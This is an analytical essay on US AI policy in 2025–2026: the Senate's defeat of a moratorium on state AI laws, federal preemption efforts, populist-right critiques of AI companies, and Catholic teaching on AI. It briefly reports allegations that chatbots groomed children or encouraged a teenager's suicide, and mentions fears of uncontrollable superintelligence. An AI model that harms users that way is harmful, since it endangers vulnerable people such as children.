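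Over the last weekend of June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise. Its text, in the Congressional Record (2025), cut the pause to five years and spared "generally applicable" laws, such as those on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But a state could keep enforcing such a law only if it dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", a phrase companies would have had good reason to test in court. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, suggested the deal might produce a lot of litigation and a new patchwork. Cantwell called it "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

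The exemptions are better evidence of priorities than any speech, because Blackburn had to bargain for them. They covered children, performers and ordinary consumer law, but not catastrophic risk. A state law modelled on SB 1047 would have applied specifically to AI models, so it would not have counted as generally applicable, and a state that took the money could not have enforced it for five years. Blackburn, who did most to defeat the moratorium, was willing to accept that restriction for one weekend.

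The deal lasted less than 24 hours, according to Andrews. More than 130 organisations concerned with children's safety and consumer protection opposed it, according to another of Cantwell's releases, the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Blackburn abandoned the deal late on Monday 30 June. News From The States reported that she objected because it gave states less room to protect children than they would have had under the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill she had sponsored. She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to delete the whole section.

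### How a close contest became 99–1

The vote came after 4 a.m. on 1 July, during 27 hours of votes on amendments. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" the night before. He blamed its collapse on "outside interests", including China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups". *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) noted that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had also opposed the moratorium.

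Cruz then withdrew the compromise. He said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have removed the moratorium without recording how anyone voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call instead. Cruz voted to delete his own provision, as did every other senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Tillis opposed the wider budget bill, and his reason for voting to keep the moratorium is unclear.

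Counting the Republicans who had committed themselves earlier gives a better estimate of opinion. Axios calculated that removing the moratorium would take four Republican votes if every Democrat supported removal. News From The States expected Josh Hawley of Missouri, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin to oppose the moratorium. Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment to delete it, and the Congressional Record lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a later co-sponsor. With Blackburn, that makes six, which suggests the Senate was really divided roughly 53 to 47 against the ten-year version.

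The five-year version might well have passed, since some of those Republicans could have followed Blackburn into the deal. Cruz said it "would have passed easily". He had just lost and had reason to say so, but Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, also thought that just hours earlier it had looked capable of surviving.

Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium's backers had no reason to vote to keep it, since a recorded vote to do so would have achieved nothing and looked like a vote against protecting children. Keeping the section could also have endangered the tax bill. The House had passed its version by a single vote, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was among the members who refused to support a final bill with the AI language. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the Senate later passed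 the bill 51–50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and the House agreed 218–214. Governor Sanders called the moratorium's removal a win for both the president's bill and the governors.

Judged by what senators gave up or risked, the vote is good evidence about very few of them. Blackburn gave up an agreement that the president reportedly liked, although defending musicians is also good politics in Tennessee. Hawley, Moran and Johnson took some risk by opposing their party's text in advance. For most of the others, deleting the moratorium was the easiest option in a vote held at four in the morning.

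### What the opponents were defending

The arguments against the moratorium fall into five groups, though many people used several at once.

| Argument | Who made it | What they had in mind | Recorded in |
|---|---|---|---|
| State authority | State legislators, attorneys general, Republican governors, Blackburn | States had acted on AI while Congress had not | Congressional Record, Senate Commerce Committee |
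| Children | Blackburn, Markey, bereaved parents, child-safety groups | Chatbots that groom children or encourage suicide; weight-loss advertising aimed at teenage girls | Brown and O'Brien, Congressional Record |
| Artists | Blackburn | Imitation of performers' voices and faces | Congressional Record |
| Consumer protection | Cantwell and other Democrats | Robocalls, deepfakes, driverless cars, biased hiring, wrongly denied medical care | Senate Commerce Committee, Congressional Record |
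| Catastrophic risk | Almost nobody on the record | One passing remark about AI "in the wrong hands" | Congressional Record |

Democrats were already opposed, so the arguments that mattered were mainly those that moved Republicans. The argument for state authority probably had the most effect, because it brought in governors and attorneys general whom Republican senators could not dismiss as liberals or enemies of the president. But a governor can argue that states should govern AI without having any view on whether AI is dangerous. Support for state authority was also conditional, at least for Blackburn, who would have let Washington overrule the states once it had laws of its own.

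Concern for children came close behind and was the reason Blackburn gave for leaving the deal. It also drew the most powerful testimony, including that of Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Protecting artists was a much narrower cause, but it mattered because Blackburn, the pivotal senator, represented Tennessee. Consumer protection covered the most laws and produced the longest lists of harms, but it mostly gave Democrats more reasons for a position they already held.

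Catastrophic risk had almost no visible influence on the vote. Neither Blackburn nor Cruz mentioned it beforehand, though this alone is weak evidence because the rules gave each side one minute and the presiding officer cut Blackburn off. But the speech of 3 June was several times longer, and its speaker spent it on biased algorithms, teenagers' mental health and the failure to regulate social media. Brown and O'Brien mention AI safety advocates among the opponents, but report them arguing that the moratorium would let the industry avoid accountability for its products. Advocates who feared a catastrophe may have chosen that argument because they thought senators would not respond to warnings about catastrophe.

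The vote is fairly strong evidence about federalism. State officials of both parties defended their power to regulate a new industry against Republican leaders in Congress, and they won. The vote shows that in 2025 Congress would not take that power away without offering anything in return, but it doesn't establish general support for state regulation. On fear of AI, it shows real concern over harm to children and distrust of large technology companies, mostly among people who had felt the same about social media. It provides almost no evidence of how many senators feared losing control of AI.

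Senators who rejected the moratorium out of concern about chatbots and country singers also left California free to require large developers to explain how they would reduce catastrophic risks. That requirement took effect in 2026.

### Preemption after the vote

After the defeat, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, immediately promised to keep working on preemption. In late 2025, supporters of preemption tried to attach a moratorium to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump had largely left the first attempt to Cruz, but he now openly asked lawmakers to act, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

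On 25 November a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress against the plan, according to their national association (NAAG, 2025). This was slightly fewer than the 40 who had signed in May, but the Republicans among them took a greater political risk by signing, because they were now contradicting a public request from their own president. Their reasons had hardly changed. They warned of scams, of chatbots "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways", and of "delusional" outputs that endanger users' mental health, as JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported. They also argued that states needed to be free to respond to risks that had yet to appear. That argument could extend to catastrophic risk, but the attorneys general did not make that connection. Congress again passed no moratorium.

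Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws that were "more than minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list such laws, according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). It also revived the threat to states' broadband money, this time without a vote in Congress.

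The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. In the department's memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general repeated the complaint about a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, before a state law can be blocked, the Commerce Department must identify and refer it, the Justice Department must sue, and a judge must grant an injunction. Companies have to obey the state law in the meantime.

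The Justice Department first went to court in April, when it joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed against Colorado on 9 April. The suit challenged a state law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and housing. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. The department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcome by race and sex while permitting some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

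Colorado's AI law was the only state law that Trump's order had named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), and David Sacks defended the Justice Department's intervention as resistance to diversity rules. The administration thus opened its legal campaign with an argument over race and sex, much as Cruz had complained of "woke AI" on the Senate floor. Catastrophic risk was marginal to the arguments both for and against state laws.

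The order was meant to make states back off from regulating AI, but they did not. By June 2026, state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, according to Future of Privacy Forum figures cited by The News International. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) also found that states were regulating AI more than before. These counts are a better measure of states' willingness to legislate than of the laws that result, and some legislators may have weakened their proposals to avoid a federal lawsuit.

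In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years as part of a federal framework. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The proposed period had fallen from ten years to five and then to three, and the bill's sponsors now offered federal rules in exchange, roughly what Blackburn had asked for in May 2025. After the Democrats won the November midterms, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard had become possible.

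## Hostility to AI companies on the populist right

Several of the Republicans who opposed the moratorium belonged to the populist right, the part of Donald Trump's coalition that puts workers, family, faith and nation ahead of business and technology interests. Their complaints against AI companies went well beyond the powers of the states, and a few of these Republicans feared superintelligence.

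Josh Hawley, the senator from Missouri, made the fullest case against AI companies in Congress. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, reached activists through his podcast, *War Room*. Joe Allen, who worked on the podcast with him, had written a book against transhumanism, the aim of using technology to surpass human limits such as ageing and death. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia congresswoman, had attacked the proposed moratorium on state AI laws as a violation of states' rights. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, could try to write his objections into state law. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, had been warning about AI for a decade, so he was more a safety advocate looking for conservative allies than a conservative new to the subject.

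The populists' opponents belonged to the same coalition. David Sacks advised the president on AI, Elon Musk ran xAI, and Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm was helping to fund the Leading the Future super PACs. Ted Cruz sided with them in the Senate. Woolf notes that the two camps had already fought over visas for foreign engineers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, traced the right's hostility to the old grievance that technology companies had silenced conservatives.

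Fred Bauer wrote in UnHerd (2025) that both camps wanted independence. Those he called "dynamists" hoped technology would make the nation independent of China, while those he called "preservationists" wanted people to be independent of Silicon Valley.

### Hawley's case against Silicon Valley

Hawley spoke on 4 September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, an annual meeting of the politicians and intellectuals around Trump's movement. The Verge's Tina Nguyen, in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, reported that nearly half of the panels dealt explicitly with technology. That evening, two dozen technology leaders dined with Trump a few blocks away. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, until recently a pariah on the right, sat next to the president.

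Hawley began with Gilgamesh, the mythical king who searches for a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. He said the "tech barons" were on the same quest. He traced their outlook to Julian Huxley, a eugenicist who championed transhumanism and wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley stressed the words "a few of us" and argued that a project to overcome common human limits must be for an elite, because it has no place for people who live by physical labour. He concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", since the American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man.

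His economic argument was more concrete. He cited an unnamed chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and said self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work almost instantly. He gave no evidence that this would happen so quickly. He said "most jobs should be reserved for humans," including driving, making contracts and advising on critical medical treatment. He also wanted to require companies to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. A ban on driverless trucks would restrict some companies more than anything in SB 1047, but it would not address the risk of a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

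Hawley said that two decades of smartphones, social media and algorithms had transferred power from the public to technology companies. He argued that AI would entrench this shift because the same companies had trained their models on other people's work. He proposed property rights in personal data, liability for companies that misuse it, and the repeal of Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability.

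Hawley said that protecting children should be the "lodestar" of any rules. He cited internal Meta documents that permitted chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and a teenager's suicide, which he said ChatGPT had encouraged. He had recently announced a Senate investigation of Meta.

He mentioned superintelligence once, as something the industry was racing toward, and never suggested that an AI system might escape human control. The worst future he described was a caste system in which genetically modified people use AI to rule everyone else. In that future the AI works exactly as its owners intend, whereas people who fear loss of control think the owners will be unable to direct it. Breaking up the largest companies might therefore prevent a ruling caste without making a superintelligence any easier to control.

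He wanted the government to inspect all frontier AI systems so that it could understand what the companies planned to build and release, a proposal that could serve both purposes. Later that month, he and a Democrat introduced a bill on advanced AI that went further.

### Superintelligence as a danger in itself

At the end of a panel called "The Need for Heroism", Miller confronted Shyam Sankar from the audience microphone. Sankar, chief technology officer of the data and defence software company Palantir, had just compared technology founders to America's Founding Fathers. According to Nguyen, Miller replied that the AI industry "shares virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". He said its leaders wanted mass unemployment followed by "UBI-based communism", in which the state pays everyone an income. He also said they saw humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence.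 A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.

Sankar conceded part of the cultural criticism, saying that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with belief in artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. But he denied that AI had to lead to a transhumanist future, and described AI as an American tool for people "rolling up their sleeves". In Nguyen's account, neither man discussed whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

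Miller had discussed it in his own talk earlier that day. He opened with human extinction, which he considers more likely than not if companies build superintelligence. He then told the audience that many people found this too speculative, and spent most of his time on the harm superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived. He wanted a worldwide halt to its development. His emphasis suggests that these speeches may not reflect what the speakers fear most, since a speaker who fears catastrophe may talk mainly about families because the audience cares about them.

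Bannon closed the conference by granting that AI could have "tremendous upsides", but warned that "you're looking into a bottomless pit" whose dangers nobody understood. His warning was vague, but it went beyond jobs and children. Allen was more specific, telling Woolf that creating something greater than the human mind, "a de facto God", was among the most blasphemous things anyone could attempt. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that evangelicals object because they believe God made humans in his image and nothing should supersede them.

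This religious objection leads to some of the same policies as the technical one, but for a different reason. A safety researcher might accept superintelligence if engineers could prove that it would stay under control, whereas Allen would presumably consider even a perfectly obedient one blasphemous. His opposition may therefore continue even if technical progress reassures other critics, but it is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

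### The reply from the right

Other conservatives thought Hawley had chosen the wrong enemy. The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia* called transhumanism "a fringe notion" and accused him of using it to sell policies that voters would otherwise reject, as Cold War conservatives had used communism. It argued that Trump's supporters cared about immigration and "wokeness" and had no reason to feel threatened by a few rich men trying to live forever.

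The article also reversed Hawley's argument about work. It argued that automation would end the United States' reliance on migrant labour, because robots could pick fruit and AI could write code that companies now assign to foreign visa holders. By this reasoning, limits on automation would help employers who want cheap foreign workers and unions that support the left.

The charge about transhumanism has some merit as a criticism of Hawley's rhetoric. But Hawley said that AI was serving transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". If so, the builders' beliefs hardly matter, and his claims about jobs, children and corporate power must be judged without reference to Huxley. The article accepted his proposals on children and data security, and even allowed for "basic regulations" to prevent something like Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.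 It therefore conceded more on loss of control than Hawley had asked for.

Its last argument was that Washington could hamper American companies but Beijing would not hamper its own, and the Chinese would "leap ahead". At the conference Michael Toscano, director of the Family First Technology Initiative, complained that under this reasoning Americans would have to give up everything, including a happier future for their children. His complaint did little to rebut the argument. Bannon was at least hard to portray as soft on Beijing. The Daily Signal reported that in the same week he called for the United States to "hard decouple" from China.

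Miller answered the argument about competition with China by saying that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first loses along with everyone else, so both governments have a reason to stop. His answer works only if control is likely to fail. If AI will faithfully serve whoever owns it, as Hawley assumed, the China argument is much stronger, because a country that stopped would face a rival with a working superintelligence. The China argument has little force against an age check on a chatbot or a rule about who pays for a data centre's electricity.

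### DeSantis and the Florida House

Applause at a conference is weak evidence of support among voters, and the 2025 polling evidence is not much better. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that both Republicans and Democrats were "70th-percentile 'not excited' about AI", which presumably means about 70 percent of each. People can be unexcited about a technology and still vote for politicians who promote it. Fortune (2026) reported a stronger figure, from a poll in which 87 percent favoured letting the government block the release of AI models that threaten national security. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that findings like this contradicted the stereotype of Republicans as opponents of regulation. Leicht's complaint that safety won approval but few votes applies here too.

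Florida was a better test, because Republicans controlled the state and its governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted to legislate. DeSantis announced his plan on 4 December 2025, while Trump was pressing states to leave AI to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal as Trump warns states to defer to authorities*. The Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025) details the plan's two parts.

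The first part of DeSantis's plan was an "AI Bill of Rights". It would let parents read their children's conversations with chatbots and receive alerts about worrying behaviour. Companies would have to tell people when they were talking to an AI, and could not use one to offer licensed therapy or use a person's name or likeness without consent. Insurers could not deny a claim based on AI alone, and state agencies could not use Chinese AI tools. The second part would stop utilities from charging residents more to support very large data centres, end taxpayer subsidies for the centres, and let local governments prohibit them. DeSantis warned of "an age of darkness and deceit", but his plan did not address the safety of frontier models or loss of control.

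The state Senate's version of the bill of rights concentrated on companion chatbots, which imitate an emotional relationship. Companies would have needed a parent's consent before letting a minor use one. Violators would have had 45 days to fix a problem before facing fines of $50,000 (Caputo, 2026, *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’*). The Senate approved the bill overwhelmingly in March 2026, but the Republican Speaker of the House, Daniel Perez, refused to bring it to a vote. DeSantis then put AI on the agenda of a special session, and the Senate passed the bill again on 28 April, by 37 votes to 1 (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). Perez announced the same day that the House would not consider it (Mitchell, 2026, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*).

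The data-centre bill did become law. DeSantis signed it on 7 May, after the Senate approved it 31–6 and the House 92–16, according to The Capitolist's *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users* (2026). It requires utilities to file new electricity tariffs for large users, and sets rules on water use and public disclosure. Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) reported that the House had rewritten the bill after talks with the White House.

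The president's position probably decided which half of DeSantis's plan survived. Perez's House opposed most of what the governor wanted, so an ordinary feud may partly explain his defeat on chatbots. But the same House passed the other half of the plan by a wide margin after the White House took part in drafting it. Caputo also reports that the administration contacted Perez to discourage the bill of rights, and Perez argued that AI regulation belonged to the federal government. The defeated bill was about protecting children, and it had the support of the governor and all but one of the state senators who voted in April.

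### Trump and his critics in 2026

Trump had already overruled the critics nationally. He signed his order against state AI laws a week after DeSantis announced the Florida plan, and DeSantis and Hawley both objected, according to The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) observed that month that Trump's views on AI were effectively Republican orthodoxy, whatever Bannon and Hawley said. In May 2026, technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back away from an executive order on AI, and Kleinman told Fortune that Sacks's side had prevailed "for now".

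The critics mostly avoided attacking the president. Raw Story, citing The Hill, reported that Republicans unhappy with the December order were holding back from direct criticism, though Bannon was especially outspoken. In 2026 Hawley told a dinner in Washington that Republicans could be "the party of the boardroom" or "the party of the covenant". According to an account published by American Compass, the populist think tank that hosted him, he took care not to criticise Trump, although his remarks amounted to a rebuke of Vice President Vance. Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026) reported that he attacked the AI companies again in June at the convention of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers.

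Bannon's demands also became more specific. More than 60 conservatives, including Bannon and Steinhauser, signed a 2026 letter asking Trump to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI systems before release (Raw Story, *Dozens of MAGA voices confront Trump over major disagreement*). The letter is the best evidence that part of the populist right wanted rules for frontier models as well as for chatbots. It is weaker evidence that the cause had won new supporters, since Steinhauser already led an AI safety campaign group and Bannon had been warning about AI since at least 2025. In September, Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders came together at an AI summit in Washington (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

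That month, Trump dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity as a "hoax", while his administration quietly split over whether to rein in the technology, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) called the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley "remarkably durable".

Republican officials below the president took the most action on data centres. In July Byron Donalds, the congressman whom Trump backed to succeed DeSantis, proposed requiring data centres to get their power and water from private sources. A pro-AI super PAC had given him $5 million in March, but he risked little with Trump or the companies. Brown (2026), in *Florida GOP lawmaker and governor candidate says AI data center legislation keeps*, notes that the idea matched a voluntary initiative of Trump's, and Donalds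 said the companies were "more than willing" to pay.

The Senate's reversal on the moratorium is still the strongest evidence of the critics' influence. Bannon and others had protested to Marsha Blackburn's office before her deal with Cruz collapsed. In a report carried by TechYes, Republican staffers and technology lobbyists gave Bannon much of the credit for the reversal. He could help stop a bill in Congress, but neither he nor Hawley could make the president sign an order or Perez hold a vote.

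The populists also lacked money. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists "MAGA populists" among six groups shaping AI politics, but not among the three that spent heavily on the midterms. Voters, meanwhile, went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Republicans who turned against data centres in 2026 were probably responding more to constituents' electricity bills than to Hawley or Bannon.

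## Religious leaders on AI in 2025

Joe Allen called superintelligence blasphemous, but he spoke for a podcast rather than a church. The Catholic Church published a long doctrinal text on AI at the start of 2025. Sixteen months later, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching, to AI. Both texts are mainly about human dignity, work, war and the power of a few companies.

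### Antiqua et Nova

The Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova* on 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education wrote the note, especially for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, and Pope Francis approved it.

The Vatican's argument starts from the meaning of "intelligence". Engineers call a system intelligent when it produces the right outputs. In Catholic thought, intelligence belongs to a whole person, who has a body, lives among other people and seeks the truth. The Vatican therefore concluded that AI is a product of human intelligence and not another form of it. It thought that confusing the two would do moral damage. If intelligence is only the ability to perform tasks, people may start to value one another by the tasks they can perform, and an unconscious patient will seem to matter less.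 The Church teaches that God made humans in his image, which gives each person a dignity that no illness or disability can reduce.

The Vatican then argued in its note that a human must remain responsible for any decision made with AI, because only a person can choose freely and answer for the choice. The note's firmest limits follow from this principle. Doctors must not delegate treatment decisions to AI, and in Francis's words, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

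The Vatican based its limits on automation more directly on dignity. It described work as a way to grow, form relationships and contribute to society as well as to earn a living. It accepted that AI could raise productivity and create jobs. But it warned that current uses could deskill workers and subject them to automated surveillance, and that human labour might lose its economic value as AI became more powerful. It wanted AI to assist human judgement, and asked governments to give high priority to job security and fair wages. Unlike Hawley, it did not list jobs to reserve for humans.

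The Vatican raised catastrophic risk late in its document, in the discussion of war. It reasoned that it is "a small step" from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and noted that some researchers therefore see an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity. It wrote that the danger "demands serious attention", but in the next paragraph it called such risks theoretical and misuse by malicious people the more pressing concern. Misuse can also be catastrophic, but the Vatican illustrated this only with past atrocities.

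The Vatican discussed loss of control in a single paragraph, in an earlier passage on responsibility. It assumed that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", but acknowledged that people's ability to control them may diminish as models learn more independently. Many safety researchers would reject the assumption, because they fear that training could give a system goals nobody chose. The claim that AI cannot really think would not reassure them, since a system's actions can be dangerous whether or not it understands anything.

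Two other passages mention artificial general intelligence, which the note treats as hypothetical. One leads into a warning against idolatry that is closer to Allen's objection than to the concerns of safety researchers. Altogether, about five of the note's 117 paragraphs deal with catastrophe, loss of control or AI that surpasses humans.

### From Francis to Leo

Ten days later, Francis welcomed the Paris summit in the Holy See's *Message of the Holy Father to the President of Republic of France* (2025) and repeated his 2024 statement to the G7 that people must keep "proper human control" over the choices AI programs make. Francis (2025) warned that without it, AI could show its "fearsome" side and threaten human dignity. He did not mention human survival. Vance spoke at the same summit four days after the date of the message.

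Francis died in April, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. Two days later Leo told them that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) defended workers during the Industrial Revolution. USCCB's *Pope Leo* (2025), from the US Catholic bishops' conference, quotes him describing "another industrial revolution" and new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labor". The comparison suggests that he is more concerned with how AI affects workers than with whether AI systems will disobey people.

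In July Leo sent a message to a United Nations conference on AI in Geneva, signed on his behalf by Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state. Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV* (2025) reported that the message assigned responsibility for AI to both developers and users, in a sentence that closely follows *Antiqua et Nova*. The Catholic Herald's *Artificial Intelligence challenges ‘tranquility of order’* (2025) reported that the message described humanity as being at a crossroads and listed the fields AI was transforming, from education and art to health care and the military. Sharing responsibility with users makes sense for a tool, but it would help little with a system that neither its developers nor its users could stop.

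### The September appeal

On 12 and 13 September the Vatican sponsored a World Meeting on Human Fraternity in Rome, with 15 roundtables on subjects from farming to sport. Pope Leo spoke to the participants about war, migrants, poverty and loneliness. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025) does not quote him on superintelligence, but others at the meeting discussed it. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark joined the roundtable on AI. Tegmark asked why a new pasta dish needs a safety check when superintelligence does not, and hoped that the pope would write an encyclical declaring AI "our tool, not our master".

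An independent roundtable of experts, technology leaders and scholars of several faiths called for limits on superintelligence in *Fraternity in the age of AI*, which they addressed to Leo, world leaders and the public. They wrote that nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and clear public consent. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which some clergy signed, set nearly the same two conditions. The roundtable also wanted a legal ban on uncontrollable systems, independent testing of AI products before deployment, and a binding treaty with an oversight body that could enforce it.

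Leo received this advice but did not issue it, and it does not bind the Church. It is also poor evidence that religious leaders had become afraid of superintelligence, because Bengio and Tegmark had both been raising the alarm since at least 2023. By September 2025 the Vatican was willing to give people like them a platform, which is some help to a campaign but well short of an endorsement.

The closest thing to a Catholic argument for those conditions came from Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. His *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* began from much the same premises as *Antiqua et Nova*. Benanti argued that only humans can bear moral responsibility, so people who build a system they cannot control, or hand it too many of their decisions, are giving up their duty. He concluded that building such a system is wrong. The argument does not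 depend on any estimate of how likely extinction is, so it may persuade people who find such estimates absurd. Benanti would apparently accept superintelligence if scientists agreed that it was controllable and the public consented. His article was an opinion piece, and its conclusion was not Church teaching.

### Ministers, bishops and other faiths

American evangelicals were better placed to reach the White House. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two ministers allied with Trump, wrote him an open letter asking for responsible acceleration of AI rather than a slowdown. They wanted powerful tools to cure disease and solve practical problems, but not smarter-than-human machines that nobody knew how to control. Their letter gave loss of control more prominence than the Vatican's much longer note did.

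The ministers risked little by sending the letter, because Trump could agree with most of it and still keep his policy of American dominance. His Action Plan that July included research on controlling AI systems, which is consistent with their request. This is not evidence that they influenced him, since many scientists and officials wanted the same thing.

The US Catholic bishops wrote to Congress in June 2025, applying the Vatican's principles to issues such as work, family life, truth and war. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in 2023, so its interest predates the political changes of 2025.

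In Hiroshima in 2024, leaders from 11 religions, including Judaism, Islam, Buddhism and Hinduism, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that a Vatican academy had launched with technology companies in 2020. Benanti, who was there, wrote in the Financial Times' *How the Catholic Church views AI* that the leaders shared concerns about how AI would affect humanity. The principles are general enough for many faiths and several companies to accept, so signing them does not show whether a signatory feared a catastrophe.

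### Magnifica Humanitas

Leo published his encyclical on 25 May 2026 but dated it 15 May, the anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. NDTV reported that a week earlier the Vatican had set up a commission of senior officials to study AI. Leo presented the 82-page text himself and said that AI "needs to be disarmed", a strong word he had chosen to attract attention, according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. He had heard from scientists, engineers, politicians, parents and teachers, some enthusiastic about AI and others afraid of increasingly autonomous weapons.

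Leo wanted governments to regulate AI robustly and to keep decisions about killing in human hands. He proposed retraining workers who lose their jobs, and raised the need for new taxes and for sharing the wealth from AI across the world. He criticised companies for racing to build more powerful algorithms and for making decisions about the future of AI on everyone else's behalf. He also discussed biased algorithms, water use and control over data. He did not ask anyone to halt technological progress. According to The Week's *Vatican issues landmark AI Encyclical* (2026), his message was that people must decide whether AI remains a tool for human flourishing or reshapes their lives to suit "power, efficiency and control". In the encyclical, Leo, like Hawley, feared the people who control AI.

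Safety advocates were disappointed. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) objected that Leo never discussed artificial general intelligence or its catastrophic risks, and that retraining could not address job losses on the scale AI companies hoped for. Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, also thought the treatment of work was superficial, but said he would forgive it for the sake of an alliance against large technology companies. He thought it was a worse flaw that Leo did not discuss misaligned superintelligence, meaning superintelligence whose goals conflict with what people want.

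Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster*, written before the encyclical, suggested that the Vatican had reason to be cautious, because superintelligence is a contested idea and the Vatican would not want later developments to contradict its teaching. Such caution is sensible for an institution that expects people to read its documents a century later, but it does not explain why Leo wrote less about catastrophe in 2026 than two Vatican departments had written in January 2025, when AI was much less capable. Transformer preferred the older text because it said more about catastrophe, though it had not said much either. The Vatican remained concerned about AI and expressed that concern with more authority, but it gave even less attention to catastrophe than before. Of the three readings, this fits "a different worry" best.

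Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch. Catholic News Service attributes his presence partly to the Minerva Dialogues, a series of conversations between church leaders and Silicon Valley executives that began nearly a decade earlier. Olah said the people who build AI need outside critics and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", because competition, ambition and financial pressure influence them. PBS News' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* also quotes him on "a real possibility" that AI will displace human labour on a very large scale. He said researchers kept finding behaviour in their models that they did not fully understand, and called aspects of the technology "mysterious, even unsettling". Olah thus came closer to the problem of loss of control than the pope did.

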